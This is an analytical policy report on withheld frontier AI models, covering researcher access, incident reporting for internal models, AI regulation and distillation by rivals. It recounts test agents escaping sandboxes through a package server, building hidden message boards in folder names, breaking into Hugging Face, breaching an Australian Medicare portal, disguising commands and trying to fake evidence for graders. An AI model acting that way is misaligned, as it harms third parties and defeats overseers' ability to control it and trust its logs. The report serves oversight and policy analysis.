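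According to Transformer's account of the risk report, Anthropic cited the time that Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models had already spent in public use when arguing about Mythos Preview's risks. If companies stopped releasing their strongest models, the public evidence for such arguments would become older and less relevant with each generation.

Access for safety researchers has not grown as much as access for other professionals. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes application routes for organisations working in cyber defence and life sciences, but none for alignment researchers. The company's programme for safety researchers excludes nonpublic models, which Anthropic reserves for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". METR is the exception. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that it has employee-level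 access to Anthropic's systems. Even official testers are not guaranteed access, as Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

For the latest Mythos model, however, the exclusion limits researchers less than it seems to. Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, is the same underlying model with safeguards around cybersecurity and biology. Researchers can query Fable to study whether the model cheats on tasks or behaves differently under test. The exclusion mainly prevents them from studying its behaviour in the fields where the safeguards intervene, and the case for vetting users is strongest in those fields.

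Mythos Preview had no public counterpart between February and June 2026, and GPT-6.1 Astra never had one. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more likely to mislead users, a kind of failure that outside alignment researchers study. These researchers can examine later models in the series, but they can't establish how often GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved, under which instructions, or whether OpenAI's explanation was right. OpenAI could give them access without releasing the model. Anthropic already vets organisations for Mythos 5.2, stores their data for 30 days by default to monitor safety, and charges them for use. Either company could make alignment research a qualifying purpose for such a programme.

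## Incident reports when the model is internal

Researchers who can't query a withheld model may still learn how it behaves if something goes wrong and the company reports it. An incident is an event in which an AI model harms someone or takes an unauthorised action that could have. For an incident to improve safety, someone has to notice it and tell a person who can act, investigators have to find the cause, and other developers or governments have to learn what they found and change what they do.

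With a public model, outsiders can take part in every step of incident reporting. Users noticed the flattery of the GPT-4o update within days, and anyone who doubted them could test the model. With an internal model, only the company's staff are watching, and they rely on monitoring software to pick out bad runs from millions of others. If the model reaches a system outside the company, the victim may see the damage without knowing where it came from. Staff report to managers, who decide whether to tell anyone else. Only the company has the logs, weights and training data that could explain the cause, so other developers learn only what it chooses to publish. The reporting of two incidents in the summer of 2026 went wrong at different steps.

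### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had announced in late June. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

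OpenAI kept the agents in sandboxes without internet access, but let them fetch software packages through Artifactory, a third-party program running on its own servers. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent left a note in Artifactory on 12 May, during training, asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents were also using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others going online without permission.

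On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's network. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and took it offline. The security team discovered that the agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory, revoked their credentials and closed the routes it knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. It concedes that some of these early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

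On 8 July agents built a new message board by writing messages into folder names. Two days later one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face was the first to recognise an attack, detecting the intrusion with software that uses language models to sort security alerts. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion and that it had told law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible, and suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one. It did not list a developer's unreleased prototype as a possibility, since outsiders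 have little reason to suspect a model they have never heard of.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July about unusual credential use prompted an investigation, but OpenAI saw no link to Hugging Face until the next day. It then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outsider's account on another service. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, the company said it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its evidence. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

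OpenAI's alert would probably have led the company to Hugging Face anyway, because the stolen credentials were in the files it recovered. But the alert came six days after the break-in ended, and Hugging Face's evidence helped confirm a suspected match within a day. If Hugging Face had not kept good logs, OpenAI would have had only its own account of what its agents had done there.

### The investigations that followed

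On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent one, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises, where they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

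The two reports differ somewhat on why the agents attacked. OpenAI emphasised that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers, and seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They believed that the scorer would check whether they had obtained each answer legitimately, so they looked for ways to fake the evidence. OpenAI's scorer did not check this. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), discusses both motives, but the difference in emphasis affects which remedy would work, because hiding answer keys better would do little about a model that is trying to deceive its grader.

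Some of the evidence was also unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents disguised one command as another. These cases were all small, but when a company's logs are the only record of an incident, a model that can alter them can mislead anyone who investigates later.

OpenAI set the terms of the independent work. The investigators did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself or the company's response. Nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could redact anything non-public and limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although they say the report notes any redaction important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits. They also admit that concern about deterring companies from inviting investigators in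 future affected some of their judgements in drafting and redaction.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the investigation's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter compared them with the access of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes, and wanted a law to compel such access if companies don't offer it. OpenAI did go beyond its original plan for a two-day visit, inviting the investigators back twice and supplying a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. But an air crash investigator would not need the airline's permission to ask why staff missed the warnings.

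Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two employees had emailed executives months earlier, warning that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reporters saw the messages, so the warning is well supported, but the claim that no extra security followed comes from the employees themselves. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

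### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began before the Hugging Face attack, but the public heard of it two months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from one government health agency, it turned to the agency Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

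Services Australia did not notice the breach, and OpenAI found it only when it went back over what it described as billions of past agent runs. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for tip-offs from the public, offering a briefing and supporting evidence. Staff opened the email the following afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline.

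The Prime Minister's office heard on 19 September. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman earlier that month, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

The public learned of the breach on 23 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in New York. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported him saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed. The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* run from 18 June, the American date of the breach. OpenAI took about 55 of those days to document what happened and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. Albanese said Altman had accepted that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

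On 16 September OpenAI had published a new framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six incidents, but not this one. OpenAI would publish cases ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to news coverage quoted in a government staffer's email. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", where OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. The delay is reasonable because announcing an unrepaired flaw invites others to exploit it, but the rule gives the company the most discretion over the incidents that matter most to outsiders.

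Services Australia, the victim, also had reasons to keep quiet. On 18 September its head of information security told the minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. If the agency had repaired its portal and both sides had stayed silent, other governments would not have known to check their own portals.

The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* quotes Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, as saying that incident reports must be timely, thorough and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had failed on these points. The complaint about thoroughness is weaker than the other two, because the email gave the agency enough information to find and confirm the flaw.

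### What "tens of thousands" of incidents means

Three days after Albanese's announcement, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The examples included bypassed guardrails, escapes from sandboxes, hijacked websites and attempts to get around monitors. Mills relied on unnamed sources and said the total could still grow.

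The number includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and incidents in internal tests as well as in the real world. In some of those tests, staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies, so the number does not mean there were tens of thousands of cases like the Medicare breach.

The number also depends on how many tests a company runs, which Mills's sources put at hundreds of thousands or more. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of one test, where the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents. A company that tests more or monitors better will record more incidents, so a rising count may be a good sign. To compare two companies, outsiders would need the number of runs, the test conditions and a common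 definition of an incident, and neither company has published these for the total that Mills reported.

Fewer incidents are known to have reached outsiders. The day before, Mills (2026) had reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that OpenAI was disclosing dozens of cases involving third parties. In one set of cases, its agents had posted more than 50 images from ChatGPT users online. The company also confirmed that agents had accessed US government websites.

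### What the law requires

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare how frontier AI laws treat models that only their developer uses. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, have nearly identical provisions. Both count a model as deployed only when a third party can use it, so a company must publish a transparency report on a released model but not on an internal one. Both also place some duties on large developers that do cover internal use:

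- publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight
- review those assessments before using a model extensively inside the company
- send the state a confidential summary of their internal-use risk assessments every quarter
- report critical safety incidents and say whether internal use was involved

California allows 15 days for an incident report and New York 72 hours. Both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

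The EU's AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use", which Kwon and Casper read as including internal deployment. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they argue that using a model to speed up commercial AI development would not qualify. Nobody has yet tested this reading. The accompanying code of practice requires signatories to report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, throughout a model's life, even if they never release the model. The Hugging Face break-in looks like the kind of incident this covers.

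These deadlines would have had little effect on either incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face attack one day after identifying its own agents as the likely attackers. The longer delay came earlier, when staff saw warning signs for weeks and did not connect them. A duty to report near misses, such as agents reaching the internet without permission in May, would have been more useful.

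If the reporting period for the Medicare breach had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August under New York's deadline or 27 August under California's, well before it sent its email. But an intrusion into a statistics portal that exposed no patient records may not count as a critical safety incident. Even if it did, the report would go to the state. Kwon and Casper write that California may pass such reports to its legislature and governor, the federal government and state agencies. They do not list foreign governments or the victim.

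Australia had no reporting duty, so disclosure was up to the companies, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The article adds that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a legal requirement. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The recommendation on reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider" making it mandatory and time-bound, though some coverage described mandatory reporting as settled. The government plans legislation for 2027. It did not release the review's findings, so other countries cannot see what it learned about the failure.

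### Three gaps in the rules for internal models

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses that these laws share with a proposed federal one. The first concerns scope. Neither state defines "extensive" internal use, so a company can argue that a model is still in development while its staff rely on it every day. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face is an even harder case, because OpenAI was only training and testing it. A company in that position could reasonably conclude that it wasn't using the model, and so no review was required before the tests began.

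The rules also assume that a model stays much the same between assessments. Released products have versions, but a company can retrain an internal model daily and connect it to new tools at any time. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and modifies throughout February. Each change may be too small to trigger a new disclosure under the company's own criteria, yet the system may be far more capable by March. At OpenAI, the prototype was in training during the weeks when the first message board existed, and the company found that unauthorised communication increased over one of its training runs. A quarterly summary from the beginning of May would not have included this, and the attack would have been over by the next one.

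The third weakness is that regulators rely on what companies tell them. Both states receive summaries without the underlying test data and cannot check them independently. For a model used only internally, European regulators get a general description of the company's safety process, because detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market. The proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights. But officials can't request a model they don't know exists, and the bill's main penalty, a ban on releasing the model, would not deter a company that doesn't plan to release it. New York partly addresses this by requiring large developers to register, but the register will list only the companies, not their internal models.

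Kwon and Casper say that internal deployment produces no signals that outsiders can see, but internal models do leave traces once they reach somebody else's network. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events in the attack on its systems. Such traces appear only after the harm has begun, however, and Hugging Face could not tell from them which model was responsible.

Closing the gaps has a drawback, which Kwon and Casper also acknowledge. If the law treated every experiment as a deployment, it would burden ordinary research, and researchers have to run models to find out whether they are dangerous. Reporting what goes wrong is less work than assessing every change in advance, so incident-reporting duties are probably the easiest to extend to models still in testing.

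### Incident databases and shared records

Public databases of AI incidents depend on outsiders noticing them. The nonprofit AI Incident Database takes public submissions and relies largely on press reports, while the OECD's monitor gathers cases automatically from the news. Neither could include the Hugging Face incident before 16 July or the Medicare incident before 23 September, because there were no public reports to collect.

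The best evidence of how much public databases miss comes from METR. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises a May 2026 report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a large amount of non-public information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a sandbox, inventing results or hiding what they had done. A public database could not have compiled these incidents from news coverage.

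METR's 44 cases and the tens of thousands in Mills's report are compatible, because METR documented its cases with some care and the larger total includes attempts that failed in tests designed to provoke them. Together, the counts suggest that companies need to record events in a consistent form before anyone can say whether misbehaviour is becoming more common.

After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that companies log all such incidents and submit the worst to investigations that independent researchers lead or at least review. Investigators would determine which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the training that encouraged the behaviour and check whether the planned fix addressed it. To do this, they would need to run the models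 themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first one could give the public the basic facts sooner. OpenAI's August arrangement partly met this standard. The investigators saw unredacted transcripts and spoke to staff, but their assignment did not include the incidents in training, where METR expects to find the causes.

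OpenAI's framework deals mainly with when the company will publish incidents. OpenAI has also started a process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Internal reporting could help prevent failures like the one in May and June, when one team saw the message board but the people responsible for incident response did not hear about it. Outsiders will not be able to tell whether the process works unless OpenAI publishes incidents that its staff caught early.

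### Harm without public access

Withholding a model stops members of the public from misusing it, but the model can still cause harm itself, as METR warned in 2025. Both the Hugging Face agents and the Medicare agent lacked safeguards that customers' models have. OpenAI later tested models on ExploitGym with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software, and found that these could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also replayed some of the agents' July runs through its products' automatic reviewer, which flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI ran these tests after the event and on its own models, but they suggest that a company gives up some protection when it uses a model without the safeguards it built for customers.

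A company's logs are a fuller record of what an internal model does than any victim has, but they can replace outside witnesses only if somebody reads them and acts, as the alert of 27 June showed. Monitoring has become faster. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* describes an incident on 20 September in which a research model got around network filters to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

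That leaves few people outside management who can report a problem. Employees can, but the two who warned OpenAI's executives later spoke to reporters anonymously because they lacked permission to talk. California's law protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. New York's law has no equivalent protection. Outside evaluators can report problems too, if the company invites them in and agrees to what they may publish.

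Victims can provide evidence that a company does not control, but they notice only some intrusions. Hugging Face noticed an attack by hundreds of agents. Services Australia missed an intrusion by one agent on a single morning, and learned of it only because OpenAI searched its old logs and decided to send an email.

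## What public release gives to rivals through distillation

Keeping a model internal prevents rivals from training on its outputs, but it does not stop the model from breaking into other people's systems. The value of withholding the outputs depends on how far behind rivals would be without them, which nobody has measured directly.

### How outputs become training data

A rival can learn from a model's finished answers, the actions it takes with tools, the reasoning it writes while working, and its judgements of other models' answers.

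The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the student to imitate good solutions to problems. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. DeepSeek was copying its own model, a normal practice that American companies also use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models. The method also works on answers collected from a competitor.

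Developers also use strong models at other stages of training. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, the models create practice tasks and remove errors and duplicates from large bodies of training text.

Tool actions show the student how to carry out a long task. When an agent repairs a program, its output includes the files it opens, the edits it makes and the tests it runs, in order. Reasoning is most useful when the answer is short. A student learns little from the final answer to a hard maths problem, but it can learn a method from the steps that led there.

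A stronger model's judgements can help a rival with reinforcement learning, where the developer has to know whether each attempt succeeded. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable judge to decide whether a model has translated a large program into another language without breaking any of its features. A rival can ask a stronger model to grade such attempts, and so train its own model on tasks it couldn't otherwise mark. A grade can be very short, so the number of words a rival collects is a poor guide to their value.

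Hindustan Times reports that American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A rival that trains a student model to imitate the result can skip much of this trial and error. The rival still needs computing power, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that the student's abilities depend partly on how much it has and partly on how many outputs it can obtain from the original model.

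### What the exact reasoning adds

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, includes an internal study of how much a student model gains from the reasoning that providers hide. OpenAI trained two versions of the same student on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version's training data included the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other's contained what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning.

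After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. But OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after further training it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that the further training was reinforcement learning and that the computing power was the amount the students could use while working on an answer.

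OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning may limit how much cyber skill passes to a copy. The result supports a modest version of that claim. The comparison after further training is more relevant because serious rivals do their own reinforcement learning. In that comparison, the advantage depended on how much the user could spend. But a well-funded attacker would spend a lot, so the advantage may survive in the cases that matter most.

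Both students learned from the teacher, so the comparison shows what a rival loses when a provider hides reasoning, but not what it gains from the visible answers and summaries. A company deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know the total gain, which would require comparing these students with one trained on none of the teacher's outputs.

### The campaigns that companies have alleged

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly got access through resellers. That month, OpenAI told Congress that activity on its platform indicated that DeepSeek was trying to distil American frontier models.

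By September the alleged numbers were much larger. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, attributes a campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and says Xiaomi harvested its own customers' coding sessions. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's finding that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot's customers may have been reading Claude's answers while Moonshot kept copies.

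| Accuser and date | Accused | Alleged volume | What they sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding by agents, tool use |
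| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million exchanges | Software engineering and long tasks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People associated with Moonshot AI | 16,000 requests at the peak | Protected reasoning |

Anthropic said it had attributed the February campaigns with high confidence. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and found that the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic did not publish the data underlying this evidence.

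OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot has less support. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (OpenAI, 30 September) stresses that the operators of the July campaign did not break OpenAI's encryption or reach its stored conversations. OpenAI was unsure whether all of them belonged to the core group it linked to Moonshot. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* (Business Today) adds that OpenAI later found similar prompts from more than 15,000 users.

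Moonshot had denied in July that it had used distillation to make its Kimi K3 model, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said then that it was too early to tell. The dates partly support the denial. K3 came out on 16 July, before the requests peaked on 24 and 25 July, so most of what OpenAI detected came too late to have trained it. Moonshot could still have used earlier outputs, or used the July outputs for a later model.

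Several leading Chinese developers dispute that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies must "break free from their reliance on shortcuts". AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred his AI division from distilling outside models. One Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly let ByteDance move ahead. Another report attributed the ban to fear of the White House, so the ban may not show how useful he thought copying was.

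Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges from February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used for the supervised fine-tuning of its R1 model, and says that each company's share would be larger by orders of magnitude. That holds only if the three companies had equal shares, and even then each share would be only about eight times larger at Lambert's lower estimate. At that estimate, MiniMax collected roughly 120 billion tokens and Moonshot 30 billion. DeepSeek collected fewer than 4 billion even at the higher estimate, less than it used for R1. Its requests included grading tasks, so each may have been more useful than a typical request, but a campaign of that size could hardly explain all of a company's progress.

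### Estimating the gain in months

Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models trail American ones using an index that combines results on many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and works out how long ago the leading American model had about the same score. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months. It was longest, at 14 months, when Chinese developers were catching up with GPT-4, and it has never been shorter than four months. The newest models in the data are from December 2025.

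The lag already reflects whatever help Chinese developers get. To estimate how much distillation contributes, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, started from computing power. According to ChinaTalk's summary, IFP reasons that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP expects this advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that adversarial distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

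If each doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings, each worth a little over three months. Recovering 6.5 months would then equal two doublings, so distillation would help a Chinese developer as much as quadrupling its computing power.

For this estimate, IFP calibrated the effect of distillation partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1. In such experiments, a strong model usually teaches a much weaker one, which has more to learn than a rival only a few months behind its teacher. The estimate also assumes that Chinese developers use computing power about as efficiently as American ones. ChinaTalk defends this assumption by pointing out that companies with more computing power can run more experiments, and that good Chinese ideas spread to American companies too.

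The estimate appears to fit the observed lag, since 13 minus 6.5 is close to seven, but distillation isn't the only help Chinese developers get. They also read published research, hire people who know what worked elsewhere, and buy training datasets months later at a fraction of the original price. If the lag is 13 months without help and seven with it, all this help accounts for about six months, and distillation for less than that. ChinaTalk instead concludes that total help is somewhat more than 6.5 months and that the lag without it would be 13 to 14 months.

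Counting unreleased models further reduces the share of catching up that distillation could explain. Epoch dates models by their public release, and ChinaTalk adds about two months for the time American companies use theirs internally, which makes the lead nine months. If computing power alone would produce a 13-month lead, distillation and every other kind of help combined account for only four months of catching up.

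Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, cited by Hindustan Times, estimates that the gap between American and Chinese AI could almost double without distillation. The article puts the current gap at three to six months, so distillation could be saving Chinese developers nearly that much time. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a lag of six and a half months and the same 16-fold American advantage in computing power, but the figures are so similar that they may come from the same few sources.

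Some analysts doubt that distillation matters this much. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, which favours government action, concedes that a teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with a student's earlier training and do not always improve the student. It adds that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning. CNAS argues that it does help, because a student that starts from better examples can solve more of the problems it later practises on. OpenAI's study is consistent with both views, since some but not all of the advantage from exact reasoning survived reinforcement learning. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict access to models.

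CNAS replies that capable companies in a fierce market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not worthwhile. That shows the gain exceeds the cost to them, but the gain could still be small, because buying answers is cheap compared with training a frontier model. Nobody has settled the matter because, as CNAS explains, an experimenter would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outsider has. Comparing benchmark results doesn't help much. Chinese models do relatively well in coding and science, where copying is probably easiest, but a company short of computing power would choose to work on those areas anyway.

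These estimates reasonably point to a gain of three to six months for rivals with enough computing power to use the outputs. The lower half of that range is more likely if the other channels matter as much as ChinaTalk suggests. The gain could change quickly as defences improve.

### Copies without the original's safeguards

A company might accept some commercial loss from copying, but a student model can also acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, which is a safety problem. Distillation cannot transfer the classifiers and monitoring around a model, and a rival can leave refusals out of the answers it trains the student on. Anthropic warns that the danger grows if the rival publishes the student's weights.

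Blocking dangerous requests does not fully prevent distillation from giving rivals abilities useful for cyberattacks. In OpenAI's study, the teacher model did only programming and defensive security work, which providers want customers to use their models for, and its student models still improved at cybersecurity. OpenAI sees a similar risk in biology, where a model that learned to help with legitimate research could help someone create a harmful pathogen.

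Distillation is responsible for only part of the harm a copy could do, because the rival would probably have developed the same abilities alone some months later, and would also have chosen its own safeguards. Distillation gives defenders that much less time to prepare. The lost time matters most for software flaws that companies can repair in a few weeks, and less for dangers that take years to address, such as weak controls on laboratory supplies.

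CNAS mentions that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan worked with a company on a system using DeepSeek's models. This confirms that Chinese developers' models reach the armed forces, but not that the system depended on copied abilities. Much weaker models can also produce propaganda.

### Defences that keep a model on sale

Companies can make copying harder without withdrawing a model. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning and uses classifiers to catch extraction attempts and leaked reasoning. It also looks for coordinated groups of accounts, and this year it has acted against several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week. When it confirms a campaign, it shuts down the whole network of accounts and shares identifying details with other providers.

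OpenAI measured its progress with automated attacks, generated by six attacker models, that adapted to the system's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI logged 16,000 attempts at the July peak. At the rates for earlier requests, about 8,600 of them would have succeeded before the change and 32 after it. Real attackers may do better, since they can keep looking for new approaches after OpenAI finishes testing. The companies also repaired the weakness that independent researchers disclosed in August.

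Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers harvest 90–99% less data under its new measures. One of them is to charge for requests that Claude refuses because it detects a distillation attempt. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic might give up 5–7% of its revenue as a result. Its willingness to risk that much revenue makes the claim more believable. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards.

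A 90% cut to the more than 180 million messages that Anthropic counted in September would still leave over 18 million in five months, more than the total it reported in February. A 99% cut would leave about 1.8 million. Anthropic can count only the copying it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller if some rivals have moved to traffic it does not recognise.

Some outputs must stay visible for the product to work. When a developer uses Claude to edit code, the tools usually run on the developer's own machine, which must receive each command. ChinaTalk points out that a rival can collect these actions and the finished code, run tests to see which attempts succeeded, and then do its own reinforcement learning without the hidden reasoning. The largest campaigns that Anthropic reported, by MiniMax and Alibaba, both targeted coding and software engineering. Coding skill is also riskier than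 most, since it helps a model exploit software flaws and build its successor. Hiding reasoning therefore protects a model's maths skills better than the coding skills that safety researchers worry about most.

ChinaTalk also describes a grey market of Chinese resellers, some of which sell their users' prompts and the model's answers as training data. These users may be ordinary programmers, so their requests need not look suspicious. When a customer uses a model through a cloud company, that company's privacy promises may also prevent the developer from seeing the traffic. Stricter identity checks would reduce both problems but make the product harder to buy. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described this general trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping access easy.

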